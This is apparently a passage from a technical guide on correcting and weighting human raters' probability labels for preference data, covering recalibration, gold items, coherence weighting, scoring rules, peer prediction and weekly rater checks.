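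Before fitting preference labels, the team has to express each one as the probability that the response without the suspicious citation is better. If the labels instead give the probability that response B is better, and the citation is in A for half of the pairs and in B for the other half, the neglectful rater's log odds are 2.94 too high on half of the pairs and 2.94 too low on the rest, so the fit finds no overall shift.

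### What one curve cannot repair

A single recalibration curve gives every label of 89% the same replacement, even when the correct values differ. Suppose half of the answers are medical, and 20% of these contain a fabricated citation, compared with 5% of the rest. A rater who ignores base rates says 89% whenever the warning sign appears. The correct figures are 67% for medical answers and 30% for the rest, but recalibration replaces every 89% with 53%, the average for all answers with the sign. The new labels are calibrated overall but still wrong for both groups, by 0.56 in log odds for medical answers and 1.00 for the rest.

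The team can fix this by fitting a separate β for each kind of item. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) applies the same straight-line correction to the combined verdicts of AI judges and lets it depend on item features such as topic. This works only for differences the team has recorded.

Conjunction errors are harder to repair. If a rater gives a claim 60% and a passage containing that claim 70%, f can't remove the contradiction for any β and any positive α, because it is a rising function and keeps the higher label higher. Separate curves for single claims and for passages could reverse the order. But a rater who averages the parts overstates the probability of longer passages more, so the correction would also have to account for the number of claims, and splitting the passage into claims is simpler.

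Recalibration can't add knowledge that a rater lacks. If a rater gives the same probability to good and bad answers, the best correction is to replace all of that rater's labels with the base rate.

### Gold items that differ from real work

Teams often add extra flawed answers to their gold items so that raters see enough of them, but this can spoil the correction. Suppose 50% of the gold items contain a fabricated citation, compared with 5% of ordinary answers. A rater who ignores the base rate is perfectly calibrated on these gold items, because 89% of the answers with the warning sign do contain a fabricated citation. The fit therefore gives β = 0 and leaves the rater's label of 89% uncorrected in the real data.

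A careful rater fares worse. Knowing that fabricated citations are rare, this rater says 30% when the sign appears, but 89% of those answers on the gold items are bad, so the fit gives β = +2.94. On ordinary work, this correction changes an accurate 30% into 89%, which is the error the team wanted to remove.

Adding the difference between the two base rates, in log odds, to the fitted β corrects this. The difference here is −2.94, which gives the neglectful rater a β of −2.94 and the careful rater a β of 0, as it should. The adjustment assumes that the warning sign is as common in flawed gold items as in other flawed answers, and likewise for good ones. It also assumes that raters treat gold items like ordinary work because they can't tell them apart.

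With that adjustment, a balanced set of gold items is better for estimating β because it contains more of the rare cases. If α is fixed at 1, the standard error of β from 100 gold items is 0.51 when 5% have the flaw and 0.28 when half do. With 20 gold items and a 5% base rate, there is a 36% chance that none contains a fabricated citation, in which case the best-fitting β is minus infinity. A team with few gold items per rater should fit one β for everyone, then partially adjust it for each rater based on that rater's own record.

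The gold answers may also be wrong. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that collecting more items usually doesn't remove the resulting bias, and that averaging or majority voting may not either. The damage is greatest for confident raters. If 5% of the gold answers are wrong at random, claims that a rater correctly rates at 99% will appear true only 94.1% of the time, so recalibration will lower their log odds from 4.60 to 2.77. A team that trains on soft labels should therefore check the gold items that its most confident raters get "wrong" before fitting a correction.

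### Rare cells and shared errors

Epping and colleagues tested recalibration in their blood-cell task, where people missed a larger share of the cancerous cells (blasts) when these were rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and earlier studies found it in radiology and airport baggage screening. It is the opposite of base-rate neglect, so a team can't know in advance whether its raters will need a positive or a negative β.

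The researchers first reanalyzed an experiment in which students knew what share of the images showed blasts. When the share was 10%, individual students missed 51.1% of the blasts, and the miss rate of majority votes rose as the crowd grew from one to seven. When 90% of the images showed blasts, larger crowds raised more false alarms instead. In nearly every other condition, larger crowds made fewer errors.

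If seven raters each miss a blast with probability 51.1%, independently of one another, their majority vote misses it 52.4% of the time. The team pays for seven judgments and gets a slightly higher miss rate than one rater would give.

The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a medical labeling platform where users compete for small prizes. Blasts made up 20% of the 750 ordinary images. A third of the images each person saw were gold items, on which the person received feedback and was ranked. The researchers varied the share of blasts among the gold items (20% or 50%) and the answer format (yes or no, or a probability on a slider), and each person worked under one of the four combinations.

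The table gives the results when 20% of the gold items were blasts. A probability below 50% for a blast counts as a miss. Each crowd label combines nine judgments.

| Labels | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, before correction | 35% to 40% | 10% to 15% |
| Individuals, each recalibrated | about 58% | about 3% |
| Crowd, yes-or-no votes | 28% | under 3% |
| Crowd, average of recalibrated individuals | about 55% | under 3% |
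| Crowd, the same average recalibrated again | about 9% | about 3% |

Averages of the raw probabilities also missed far fewer blasts than yes-or-no votes did. An uncertain "40%" raises the average, whereas a "no" counts as zero.

Recalibrating individuals probably reduced their total errors, although it can seem to have made them worse. At the middle of each range, individuals mislabeled about 17.5% of all images before recalibration and about 14% after. When only one image in five shows a blast, the probability of a blast passes 50% only if the evidence is more than four times as likely with a blast as without one. With weaker evidence, an honest rater stays below 50%, which counts as a miss if the cell is a blast. A team that considers misses more serious than false alarms can lower the cutoff without changing the labels. If it considers a miss four times as serious, the best cutoff for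 flagging an image is 20%.

The average of nine recalibrated labels was too low for a different reason. Suppose each rater notices something twice as likely in a blast as in another cell. At a base rate of 20%, each one correctly says 33%, and the average is 33%. If three of them made independent observations, the combined odds are 0.25 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2, a probability of 67%. With nine independent observations, the probability would be 99%. An average cannot exceed its highest label, so it cannot reflect the added evidence of several people independently becoming suspicious.

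Real raters look at the same image and notice many of the same things, so the correct figure lies somewhere between 33% and 99%. Gold items show where in that range it falls. In one example dataset, roughly 75% of the images with an average label between 29% and 43% were blasts. The second recalibration therefore raised such labels above 50%, which corrected the classification of most of the missed blasts. By the same calculation as before, the crowd then mislabeled only about 4% of all images.

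When the researchers recalibrated the average, the miss rate fell steadily as they added more judgments. Without recalibration, it stayed near 55% however many they combined. Averaging removes errors that differ from rater to rater but leaves the regular error that raters share, which recalibration removes.

The individual corrections may not have been necessary. Epping and colleagues recalibrated averages of individually recalibrated labels, but did not try recalibrating an average of raw probabilities. That simpler method needs no gold record for each rater, so a labeling team should try it first.

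Balanced gold items, with 50% blasts, also reduced misses, because raters who saw blasts more often in the feedback became readier to report them. This increased false alarms and made the split between the two types of error more even. Recalibrating individuals then made little difference to their misses and false alarms. Recalibrated averages were the best-calibrated labels under both kinds of feedback. Epping and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy on gold items whose mix matches real work, and giving feedback on a separate set whose mix is chosen to counteract bias.

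### Classifiers trained on the corrected labels

Epping and colleagues also trained image classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the true answers on new images. The classifiers mostly repeated the pattern in their labels. With 20% blasts in the feedback, the classifiers trained on the twice-recalibrated labels missed the fewest blasts and gave far better calibrated probabilities than the others.

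The classifiers trained on yes-or-no votes missed 24% of the blasts, while the votes themselves missed 28%. However, every classifier was less well calibrated than the labels it had learned from. A reward model trained on corrected labels may have the same problem, so the team should also check the model's probabilities on gold pairs.

The experiment used a single task with a right answer, and the rare class was the same on every image. Preference pairs have no such class unless the team defines one, such as "the response with the citation is worse". The finding that averaging good probabilities can produce a bad one is the most likely to apply to preference pairs, because its explanation does not depend on what people are judging.

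### Vote shares as probabilities

Plain votes have a similar problem. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 human-labeled datasets and found that the share of raters who chose an answer usually understated the chance that it was correct. Suppose two answers are equally likely at the outset, and ten raters are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. If seven choose A, the vote share is 70%, but the probability that A is correct is 97%.

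More elaborate methods made the opposite error. The Dawid–Skene model (1979) estimates each rater's error rates from the pattern of agreement among raters, then combines their votes as if their errors were independent. Its probabilities tended to be too extreme, as one would expect if raters share some of their errors. Its average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was still smaller than that of vote shares on a task about whether one sentence follows from another (6.8 percentage points versus 16.9).

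Singer and colleagues used items with known answers to correct the probabilities. For two options, their method is equivalent to fitting α with β fixed at 0. This correction reduced the average gap for vote shares only slightly, from 12.0 to 10.6 points. Averaging the vote shares with Dawid–Skene's probabilities before correcting them reduced the gap to 8.5 points, because the two opposite errors partly canceled.

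A team should correct vote shares this way only when a response can be right or wrong. If seven of ten people prefer one poem to another, the Bradley–Terry model is meant to learn that 70%, and recalibrating it to 97% would misrepresent a difference in taste as near certainty.

### Weighting raters by their record

A team with several raters per item can also weight some raters more heavily than others. The weights could come from an AI judge of bias, as in Horter and colleagues' experiment, or from the raters' answers to gold items. If raters err independently and the two options are equally likely, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability p is the log odds of p. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and one who guesses at random gets 0.

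Li adjusts these weights for luck. If a judge has answered c of n gold items correctly, the weight is

ln((c + 1) / (n − c + 1)).

A judge with 16 correct answers out of 20 gets a weight of 1.22, while one with 4 out of 5 gets 0.92, because 5 items are weaker evidence of skill than 20. A judge with 6 out of 20 gets −0.76, so that judge's vote for A counts as evidence for B.

Li used such weights to test whether it is better to drop weak judges or keep them, using four sets of response pairs with known answers and panels of 38 to 174 AI judges and reward models. Li fitted the weights and the recalibration on half of each set and tested them on the other half. Keeping only the five most accurate judges raised the log loss, a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, by 19% to 123% compared with keeping all the judges. Weak judges helped because their disagreement marked the difficult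 pairs. But without recalibration, dropping weak judges sometimes gave better results.

This is an argument against excluding raters, but the conditions were unusually favorable. Human projects typically have three to five raters per item, and each rater sees only a small part of the data. Reversing a person's votes would also be rash, because about 6% of people who guess at random would get 6 or fewer out of 20 right, and a rater who does worse than that may have misread the scale. The team should ask the rater about the low score before changing any labels.

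### Adjusting answers that contradict each other

Coherence weighting doesn't require gold items, which are expensive and can't be made for some questions because nobody knows the answer yet. The team asks each rater several questions whose probabilities must be consistent with one another, and gives more weight to raters whose answers are.

Suppose response A gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened and response B gives 1933. The team asks a rater for the probability that A's date is right, that B's date is right, and that one of the two is right. Both dates can't be right, so the first two probabilities must add up to the third.

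| | A's date is right | B's date is right | One of them is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, stated | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| Rater 1, adjusted | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| Rater 2, stated | 70% | 20% | 90% |

The calculation has four steps:

1. **Measure the violation.** Rater 1's probabilities for the two dates add up to 50%, which is 30 points short of 80%. Rater 2's answers fit together.
2. **Adjust the answers.** The nearest coherent set spreads the 30 points evenly, so each of Rater 1's answers moves by 10 points.
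3. **Calculate a weight.** The distance between the stated and adjusted answers is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.17. One common formula sets the weight at e^(−5 × distance), which is 0.42 for Rater 1 and 1 for Rater 2. A number larger than 5 would punish incoherence more severely.
4. **Average.** The combined probability for A's date is (0.42 × 40% + 1 × 70%) / 1.42, or 61%. A plain average of the stated answers would be 50%.

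*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) presents a theorem by Predd and colleagues which guarantees that the adjusted answers from the second step score better than the originals, whatever the truth is. In the example, Rater 1's total squared error falls by 0.03 whether A's date is right, B's is right or neither is. The guarantee covers only the total, so moving the label for A's date from 30% to 40% still makes that label worse if the date is wrong.

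For conjunction errors, the adjustment removes the contradiction but not all of the overstatement. If a rater gives two independent claims 80% and 60%, and averages them to 70% for the whole passage, the adjustment changes both the 60% and the 70% to 65%. If the rater's original answers for the two claims were correct, the figure for the passage should be 48%, and the adjustment has made the second claim's label less accurate.

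### How much coherence weighting helps

Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) reported in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* that combining adjustment with weighting improved accuracy by up to 30% over a plain average. In their study, 58 students judged four related statements on each of 60 topics. For one topic, the statements were that the first man on the moon was Neil Armstrong, was not Armstrong, was Buzz Aldrin, and was either Armstrong or Aldrin.

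Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalyzed these data to measure the effect of the weights alone. They adjusted everyone's answers, then compared weighted averages with unweighted ones. The weights reduced the average error by up to 21.4%. In a second dataset, where 2,858 people solved problems about two species of turtle that required Bayes' rule, the reduction was up to 38.0%. Both figures are the best results among many combinations of formula and group size, so a team should expect smaller reductions.

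The weights worked better when related statements were far apart than when they came one after another. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will answer 100%, 0% and 100% in either case, without trying to be consistent. Someone who is guessing can easily keep adjacent answers consistent but will probably contradict a guess made 60 questions earlier, so coherence is better evidence of knowledge when the statements are spread out.

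People can also be coherent without knowing anything. In the turtle data, four participants answered 50% to every question, which happened to satisfy the rules. In large groups, the harshest weights gave these people so much influence that accuracy fell. Raters who are certain of a false answer can pass the check too. Well-chosen questions can catch some of these raters. A rater who says 50% to all three questions about the bridge violates the rule, because 50% and 50% should add up to 100%, and the formula above gives that rater a weight of only 0.24.

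Coherence on one set of questions was a weaker guide to accuracy on a different set than on the same set. When Collins, Mandel and colleagues based the weights on a person's answers to other general-knowledge topics, accuracy improved only slightly, and the improvement nearly vanished when related statements were next to each other. Weighting by answers to other questions helped more in the turtle problems, where every question required the same rule. Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, likewise found that weighting helped less on unrelated items than on those used to calculate the weights. A coherence score from a hiring test is therefore a poor basis for weighting a rater's labels months later.

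Adjustment seems more dependable than weighting. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, it always improved accuracy, while the benefit of weighting varied with the method. Mandel and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave intelligence analysts a problem about four tribes. The analysts' probabilities for the tribes added up to well over 100%. Adjusting them to total 100% reduced the average error by 35%, and then averaging the adjusted probabilities across all 50 analysts brought the reduction to 61%. Weighting the analysts by coherence did slightly worse than weighting them equally.

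Part of the 61% reduction in error came from averaging itself, which pulls every answer toward 25%. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. Unlike the random averages, though, the analysts' averages also came closer to the correct order of the tribes as the group grew, so their answers contained some information.

These methods require several judgments per item instead of one. A team could spend the same money on more raters, and in the analysts' data most of the gain from averaging came from the first three people. Asking related questions makes most sense when raters already judge several claims in a response, because the team can then compare answers it has already paid for.

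### Weighting by agreement

Another method without gold items compares raters with their colleagues. In *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023), raters chose a category for a text and said how sure they were. The method corrects this confidence using a ratio. It divides how likely the rater is to choose a category when a colleague has also chosen it by how likely the rater is to choose it when colleagues have not. With two categories, a rater who is 80% sure has odds of 4 to 1. A ratio of 2 raises the odds to 8 to 1, or about 89%.

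Wu and colleagues tested the method on two COVID-19 datasets. They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and here counts every category equally. Using raters' stated confidence in soft labels improved the score from 71.0 to 73.7 on tweets about vaccines and from 68.2 to 71.1 on reports debunking false claims. Adding the correction for agreement raised the score from 74.5 to 75.2 on the tweets, where the labels also included raters' second choices, but on the debunking reports it lowered the score from 71.1 to 70.4 and worsened calibration. The researchers think there was too little overlap between raters to estimate agreement across ten categories.

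The gains from stated confidence are encouraging because they come from real raters, but they do not show that the probabilities were accurate. Raters gave grades, such as 1 to 5, and the researchers tried several ways of converting these to probabilities, then kept the one that produced the best classifier. Results also varied widely between splits of the data.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge a more basic weakness of the method, which is that poor raters may agree with each other. Suppose three of four raters ignore the base rate in the citation example. Whenever they see the warning sign, all three say that the citation is fabricated, and the careful rater disagrees. The method would raise the confidence of the three and lower that of the careful rater, who is right 70% of the time. Most people may err in the same direction when they neglect base rates or average, so correcting for agreement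 could strengthen the error that the team wants to remove. A few dozen gold items with a harmless warning sign would reveal the problem.

### Choosing between correction, weighting and exclusion

Whether to recalibrate individual labels or their average depends largely on how many raters judge each item. With one rater per item, the team should recalibrate individual labels, using a shared curve for raters with few gold items. With three or more, it should start by recalibrating the average, separately for kinds of items with different base rates. The gold items used to fit this correction need as many raters as ordinary items have, because the right correction depends on the number of raters.

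Exclusion remains the sensible default for raters who choose badly on gold items, since their labels contain little information for a correction to recover.

| Method | Data needed | Errors repaired | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate each rater | Stated probabilities on gold items, ideally 100 or more per rater | Regular over- or underconfidence, neglect of a fixed base rate | Base rates that vary within a kind of item, conjunction errors, lack of knowledge |
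| Recalibrate the average | A few hundred gold items, each with the usual number of raters | Regular errors that raters share, averages that are too cautious | Shared errors that vary within a kind of item |
| Adjust related answers | Several connected questions per item, no gold items | Contradictions between a rater's answers | Answers that are consistent but wrong |
| Weight by record | Gold items for every rater | Too much influence for weak raters | Errors that all raters share |
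| Weight by coherence | Several connected questions per item, no gold items | Some of the influence of raters who are guessing | Confident false beliefs, some constant answers of 50% |
| Weight by agreement | Several raters per item with enough overlap, no gold items | Individual carelessness or inflated confidence | Shared errors, which may grow |
| Exclude raters | A test or gold items that predict the quality of labels | Bad choices as well as bad probabilities from those who leave | Errors of those who stay, and the loss of good preferences |

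## Paying for accurate confidence and checking raters over time

A correction fitted on gold items works only while the rater keeps using the scale the same way, and pay can change how people use it. Raters on a flat fee have little reason to consider whether they are 70% or 90% sure, and a badly designed bonus can give them a reason to exaggerate. What researchers know about this comes mostly from mathematical theory, along with a large laboratory experiment on incentives and a small experiment with preference labels.

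### Paying for honest probabilities

A team that pays raters for their probabilities on gold items encourages exaggeration if it deducts money in proportion to the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. A rater who believes a claim is 70% likely to be true has an expected distance of 0.42 if they say 70%, but only 0.30 if they say 100%.

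Squaring the distance solves the problem. If a rater believes p and states q, the expected squared distance is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The rater can't change p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p. A rater who believes 70% therefore expects a loss of 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 50% and 0.30 by saying 100%. A rule under which people do best by stating what they believe is called a proper scoring rule. This one is the Brier score. (The forecasting tournaments counted both possible outcomes of each event, which doubles every figure.)

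This payment only weakly discourages small exaggerations. If the team pays 20 cents per gold item, minus 20 cents times the loss, a rater who believes 70% but reports 80% expects to lose a fifth of a cent. Near 100%, the incentive almost disappears. Reporting 99.9% instead of 99% adds less than 0.0001 to the expected loss, although it raises a soft label's target reward gap by 2.3. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper and penalizes this exaggeration far more, adding 0.014. It suits soft labels better because it has the same formula as the cross-entropy loss. However, it needs a cap, because a wrong answer given at 100% would otherwise incur an infinite penalty.

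Both rules assume that raters care only about their average pay. Under the Brier score, saying 50% guarantees a loss of 0.25 whatever happens, so a rater who dislikes risk may report a confidence closer to 50% than they actually hold. Spreading the money over many small payments reduces this problem because luck then has less effect on total pay.

### Why higher pay does not cure base-rate neglect

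A proper scoring rule rewards people for stating their beliefs, including mistaken ones. When the warning sign appears in the citation example, the neglectful rater sincerely believes 89% and expects a loss of 0.10 for saying so. The correct probability is 30%, so the actual average loss is 0.56. But the rater would expect a loss of 0.45 for saying 30%, so the payment rule discourages the correct answer.

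Paying more for correct answers doesn't seem to improve accuracy much. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave problems to 1,236 students in Nairobi, offering some a bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer and others $130, more than the median student's monthly income. Students offered the larger bonus spent about 40% more time on the problems. On base-rate problems stated in percentages, 11% of answers were roughly correct with the small bonus and 8% with the large one, and the confidence interval rules out an improvement of more than 4 percentage points. When the problems used counts and a diagram, the share was 25% with the small bonus and about 33% with the large one. That difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment can't rule out a gain of up to 18 percentage points.

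The large bonus clearly helped only on the Cognitive Reflection Test, where it raised the share of correct answers by 10 percentage points. Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps people resist a tempting first answer, but that base-rate problems also require the right way of looking at the problem. Paying raters more therefore can't replace training them. The team can at least show raters the expected loss implied by their confidence next to their actual loss. A rater whose expected loss was 0.10 and whose actual loss was 0.56 has a reason to ask for help.

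### Why calibration alone is a poor test

A team that keeps the best-calibrated raters may keep people who can't tell likely events from unlikely ones. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) illustrates this with a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one, and another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

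The Brier score is the sum of two parts. To calculate them, the team groups a rater's labels by the probability stated:

- The calibration score is the average squared distance between the stated probability and how often the claims in that group turned out to be true.
- The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are within each group. It is low when the rater separates true claims from false ones.

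The table gives these scores for three raters in the citation example, averaged over all answers, with and without the warning sign.

| Rater | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses Bayes' rule | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Says 5% every time | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ignores the base rate | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Selecting raters on calibration would treat the careful rater and the one who always says 5% as equally good. Foster and Hart recommend the Brier score instead, which ranks the careful rater first and the neglectful rater last, even though the two separate good answers from bad ones equally well. If the team plans to recalibrate the labels, it should choose raters on refinement, which recalibration can't improve.

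However, refinement is an unsafe basis for pay because a rater could state a slightly different probability for every item, such as 61%, 62% and 63%. Each group would then contain one item, giving a perfect refinement score of 0. The team should calculate refinement using a few broad groups and base any payment on the Brier score.

### Prizes and cutoffs

A proper scoring rule also stops rewarding accurate confidence if the team pays only the top scorers. Suppose 100 raters judge the same ten independent claims, each 70% likely to be true, and the lowest total loss wins a prize. If everyone says 70% every time, they all tie, and each has a 1% chance of winning a random tiebreak. If one rater instead says 100% every time, their expected loss rises from 2.1 to 3.0, but their chance of winning rises to 15%, because they beat everyone else whenever at least nine of the claims are true.

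A bonus for beating a fixed cutoff causes the same problem. If the bonus requires a total loss below 1.2 on these ten claims, an honest rater earns it only when all ten are true, which has a probability of 2.8%. A rater who says 100% every time earns it when at most one claim is false, which has a probability of 15%. A team that wants usable probabilities should pay each rater in proportion to their own score, regardless of how other raters score.

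### Paying for preferences that have no right answer

These methods don't work for a choice between two poems, because nothing will show which rater was right. Paying raters for agreeing with a colleague would encourage them to guess the popular choice. Economists have developed payment rules called peer prediction, which compare raters' answers in ways that reward honesty.

*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) presents a payment rule for comparisons like those in preference data. Suppose rater 1 compares poems A and B, rater 2 compares B and C, and rater 3 compares A and C. If raters 2 and 3's choices place C between A and B, rater 1 earns a bonus for agreeing with the order they imply and pays a penalty for contradicting it. For example, if A beats C and C beats B, rater 1 earns the bonus by choosing A. If their choices don't place C between A and B, rater 1's choice doesn't affect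 pay.

If the other raters are honest, a rater who prefers A has some reason to expect them to rank A higher too, so choosing A pays best on average. Chen and colleagues prove that no other strategy shared by all the raters pays more. Their proof assumes that raters start with the same beliefs, care only about average pay and have preferences that tend to form a consistent ranking. Honesty still had the advantage in real data on sushi preferences, which did not perfectly fit these assumptions. The method needs at least three responses to each prompt, which many preference datasets don't have.

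In the Bayesian truth serum, described in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004), each rater makes a choice and predicts how others will choose. Answers that are more common than people predicted get high scores. If 40% of raters choose B and everyone predicted 25%, each vote for B scores ln(40/25), or 0.47, while each vote for A scores ln(60/75), or −0.22. Raters also earn points for accurate predictions. This scoring rewards honesty because people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than other people do, so someone who prefers B will think that others have underestimated its popularity.

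The truth serum's guarantee requires an unlimited number of raters, again with the same starting beliefs. It also assumes that they use Bayes' rule to predict other people's answers, which is the skill in doubt here.

Other researchers have tried to relax some of these assumptions. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) calls the need for shared starting beliefs the biggest barrier to practical use and proves that a large, diverse pool can make up for differences in those beliefs, though it concerns language models. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) designed a rule for two-option questions that keeps honesty the best policy even for raters who dislike risk.

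Neither peer prediction nor the truth serum compares answers with the facts, so neither can reliably detect an error that most raters share. Suppose 80% of raters ignore the base rate and call a citation fabricated, while 20% correctly say that it is probably real. The truth serum gives the correct answer a score of −0.41 if everyone predicted that 30% would choose it, but 0.69 if everyone predicted 10%. It rewards answers that are more common than raters predicted, so it can expose a common error only when the majority underestimates how many raters disagree.

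Raters can also agree for reasons that have nothing to do with quality. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that raters can coordinate on features visible at a glance, such as an essay's length or formatting, without reading the essay. They prove that when such shortcuts exist, no payment rule of this kind can guarantee that honest evaluation will pay best. Raters who all consult the same chatbot create a similar problem. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, address it by allowing for how well raters' answers match AI-generated labels.

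Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler method than peer prediction, in which a team checks a random share of the work against trusted evaluations, pays raters for agreement on those items and pays a fixed amount for the rest. This takes fewer trusted evaluations than adding them to peer prediction, provided the peer-prediction rule meets a condition that held for every applicable rule they knew of. A team that asks raters to predict their colleagues' votes can also pay them by using the Brier score to compare each prediction with a randomly chosen colleague's vote, but those votes will contain any bias that most raters share.

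### Expert checks and repeated items

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare two ways to check whether preference raters are making an effort. An expert can judge some of the same pairs, or the rater can see some pairs twice. In their model, a rater judges a share η of the pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. The chance that the rater agrees with the expert is

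(1 + cη)/2,

where c is close to 0 if most pairs are close calls. For example, if the rater and the expert each have a 70% chance of preferring the same response, c is 0.16. A rater who is always careful then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who flips a coin on a fifth of the pairs agrees 56.4% of the time.

Detecting such a small difference takes many pairs. On three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 pairs per rater, even with the best possible test. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, the company might as well pay the expert to do the labeling.

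For repeated pairs, the chance that a rater makes the same choice twice is

(1 + (1 − δ)η)/2,

where δ is the chance that even a careful judgment amounts to a guess. With δ = 0.02, a value the researchers use in some calculations, the careful rater repeats 99% of choices and the rater who flips a coin on a fifth of the pairs repeats 89%. This is a much larger difference than the expert check produces, and nobody has to pay an expert.

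Real raters may be much less consistent than this. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study, people repeated only 68% of their choices overall. If those people were judging carefully, δ would be 0.64, and the gap between the two raters would shrink from 10 points to under 4. A team should measure how often its good raters repeat their own choices before treating inconsistency as a sign of carelessness.

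The model also assumes that careless raters guess at random, but someone who always picks the longer response without reading either one will pass every repeat check. Probability errors can also be consistent, as when a rater ignores the base rate and says 89% both times. Repeats reveal random variation in a rater's probabilities, but not whether those probabilities are right.

### Choosing gold items

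Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in a companion paper, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, that gold items need near-certain answers and should look like ordinary work. They suggest using a few tens of items, or up to a hundred. A team can find candidates by having people review the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident.

They tested this on Prolific with 90 raters, each of whom judged nine pairs of responses for safety, including two gold items. Half of the raters had ordinary-looking gold items, and the others had the same pairs with an added instruction, such as "select Response 2". Raters who got both ordinary-looking items right were 92.2% accurate on the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. With the added instruction, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap was 4 points larger with the ordinary-looking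 items, but because each rater judged so few pairs, the standard error of this difference is about 5 points.

These items can detect carelessness but not errors in probabilistic reasoning. If the right answer is obvious, a rater who ignores base rates will still get it right, and a rater who always says 100% will have an excellent Brier score. Choosing items with a reward model can also introduce that model's biases, such as a preference for length.

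To test confidence labels, the team needs questions that it can answer with certainty but the rater cannot. For example, the team could look up a citation with an odd journal title and confirm that the work exists. A rater who sees only the title should put the chance that the work exists at about 30%.

### How to structure a bonus

Liu and colleagues also compare bonus schemes with an ideal in which the company could see each rater's effort directly. A binary scheme pays a fixed bonus to raters who pass a check, while a linear scheme pays raters in proportion to the share of checked items they pass. Both fall short of the ideal because careful raters sometimes lose money through bad luck, and risk-averse raters want compensation for that risk.

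With n checked items, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the binary scheme and 1/n under the linear one, which is the fastest rate possible under any scheme. Going from 25 to 100 checked items therefore cuts the linear scheme's shortfall to a quarter, but the binary scheme's only to about two fifths. These rates apply when n is large and don't show which scheme is better when n is small. Linear pay has another advantage for confidence labels because it keeps the Brier score proper, while a cutoff does not.

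### A weekly schedule for one rater

The following schedule suits a rater who makes about 1,000 likelihood judgments a week. It adds 100 items: 50 gold items, 30 repeats, and 20 single claims taken from passages that the rater judges on another day. Each claim and its passage form a conjunction pair. The thresholds are calculated from stated assumptions, and nobody has tested the schedule.

| Check | Number per week | What sets off the alarm | False alarms per week | Chance of catching a problem in one week |
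|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold items | 50 | The rater's probabilities imply far too many or too few flaws | 0.5% | 97% if the rater ignores the base rate |
| Repeats | 30 | The rater changes 10 or more choices | 1.0% | 98% if the rater always flips a coin |
| Conjunction pairs | 20 | The rater puts 5 or more passages over 10 points above their claim | 0.6% | 99% if the rater averages the claims |

The team adds up the rater's probabilities on the 50 gold items to get the expected number of flaws, then compares it with the actual number. The team flags the rater if the difference is more than three times the square root of the sum of q(1 − q), where q is each stated probability. In the citation example, the 50 items will contain two or three fabricated citations on average. The careful rater's probabilities also add up to about 2.5, while the neglectful rater's add up to about 14. Flaws must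 be as common among the gold items as in ordinary work, or the check will penalize careful raters.

The false-alarm rate is based on good raters repeating 85% of their choices, where a choice is whether the rater's probability is above or below 50%. If they repeat only 68%, the limit has to rise to 16 changes to keep false alarms near 1%, and it would then catch only 43% of raters who always choose by coin flip.

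In each conjunction pair, the rater judges a passage that combines two independent claims, and judges one of those claims separately. The rater would give the claims about 60% and 80%, and the 60% claim is the one judged separately. A coherent rater should give the passage about 48%, while one who averages the two probabilities will say 70%. The calculation assumes that each answer varies randomly by about 10 points, so smaller contradictions don't trigger the alarm.

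Together, the checks would give a good rater a false alarm in about 2% of weeks, so 64% of good raters would have at least one false alarm in 50 weeks. The team should therefore act only if a rater fails the same check two weeks in a row. This reduces the risk of an unnecessary response over 50 weeks to about 0.7%, if false alarms are independent from week to week. It still catches the neglectful rater within two weeks about 94% of the time.

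A rater who repeatedly fails gold items needs retraining on base rates or a new correction, and one who fails conjunction pairs needs practice splitting passages into claims. A rater who changes too many choices is more likely rushing or working from unclear instructions, so the team should talk to the rater and look at the time spent per item.

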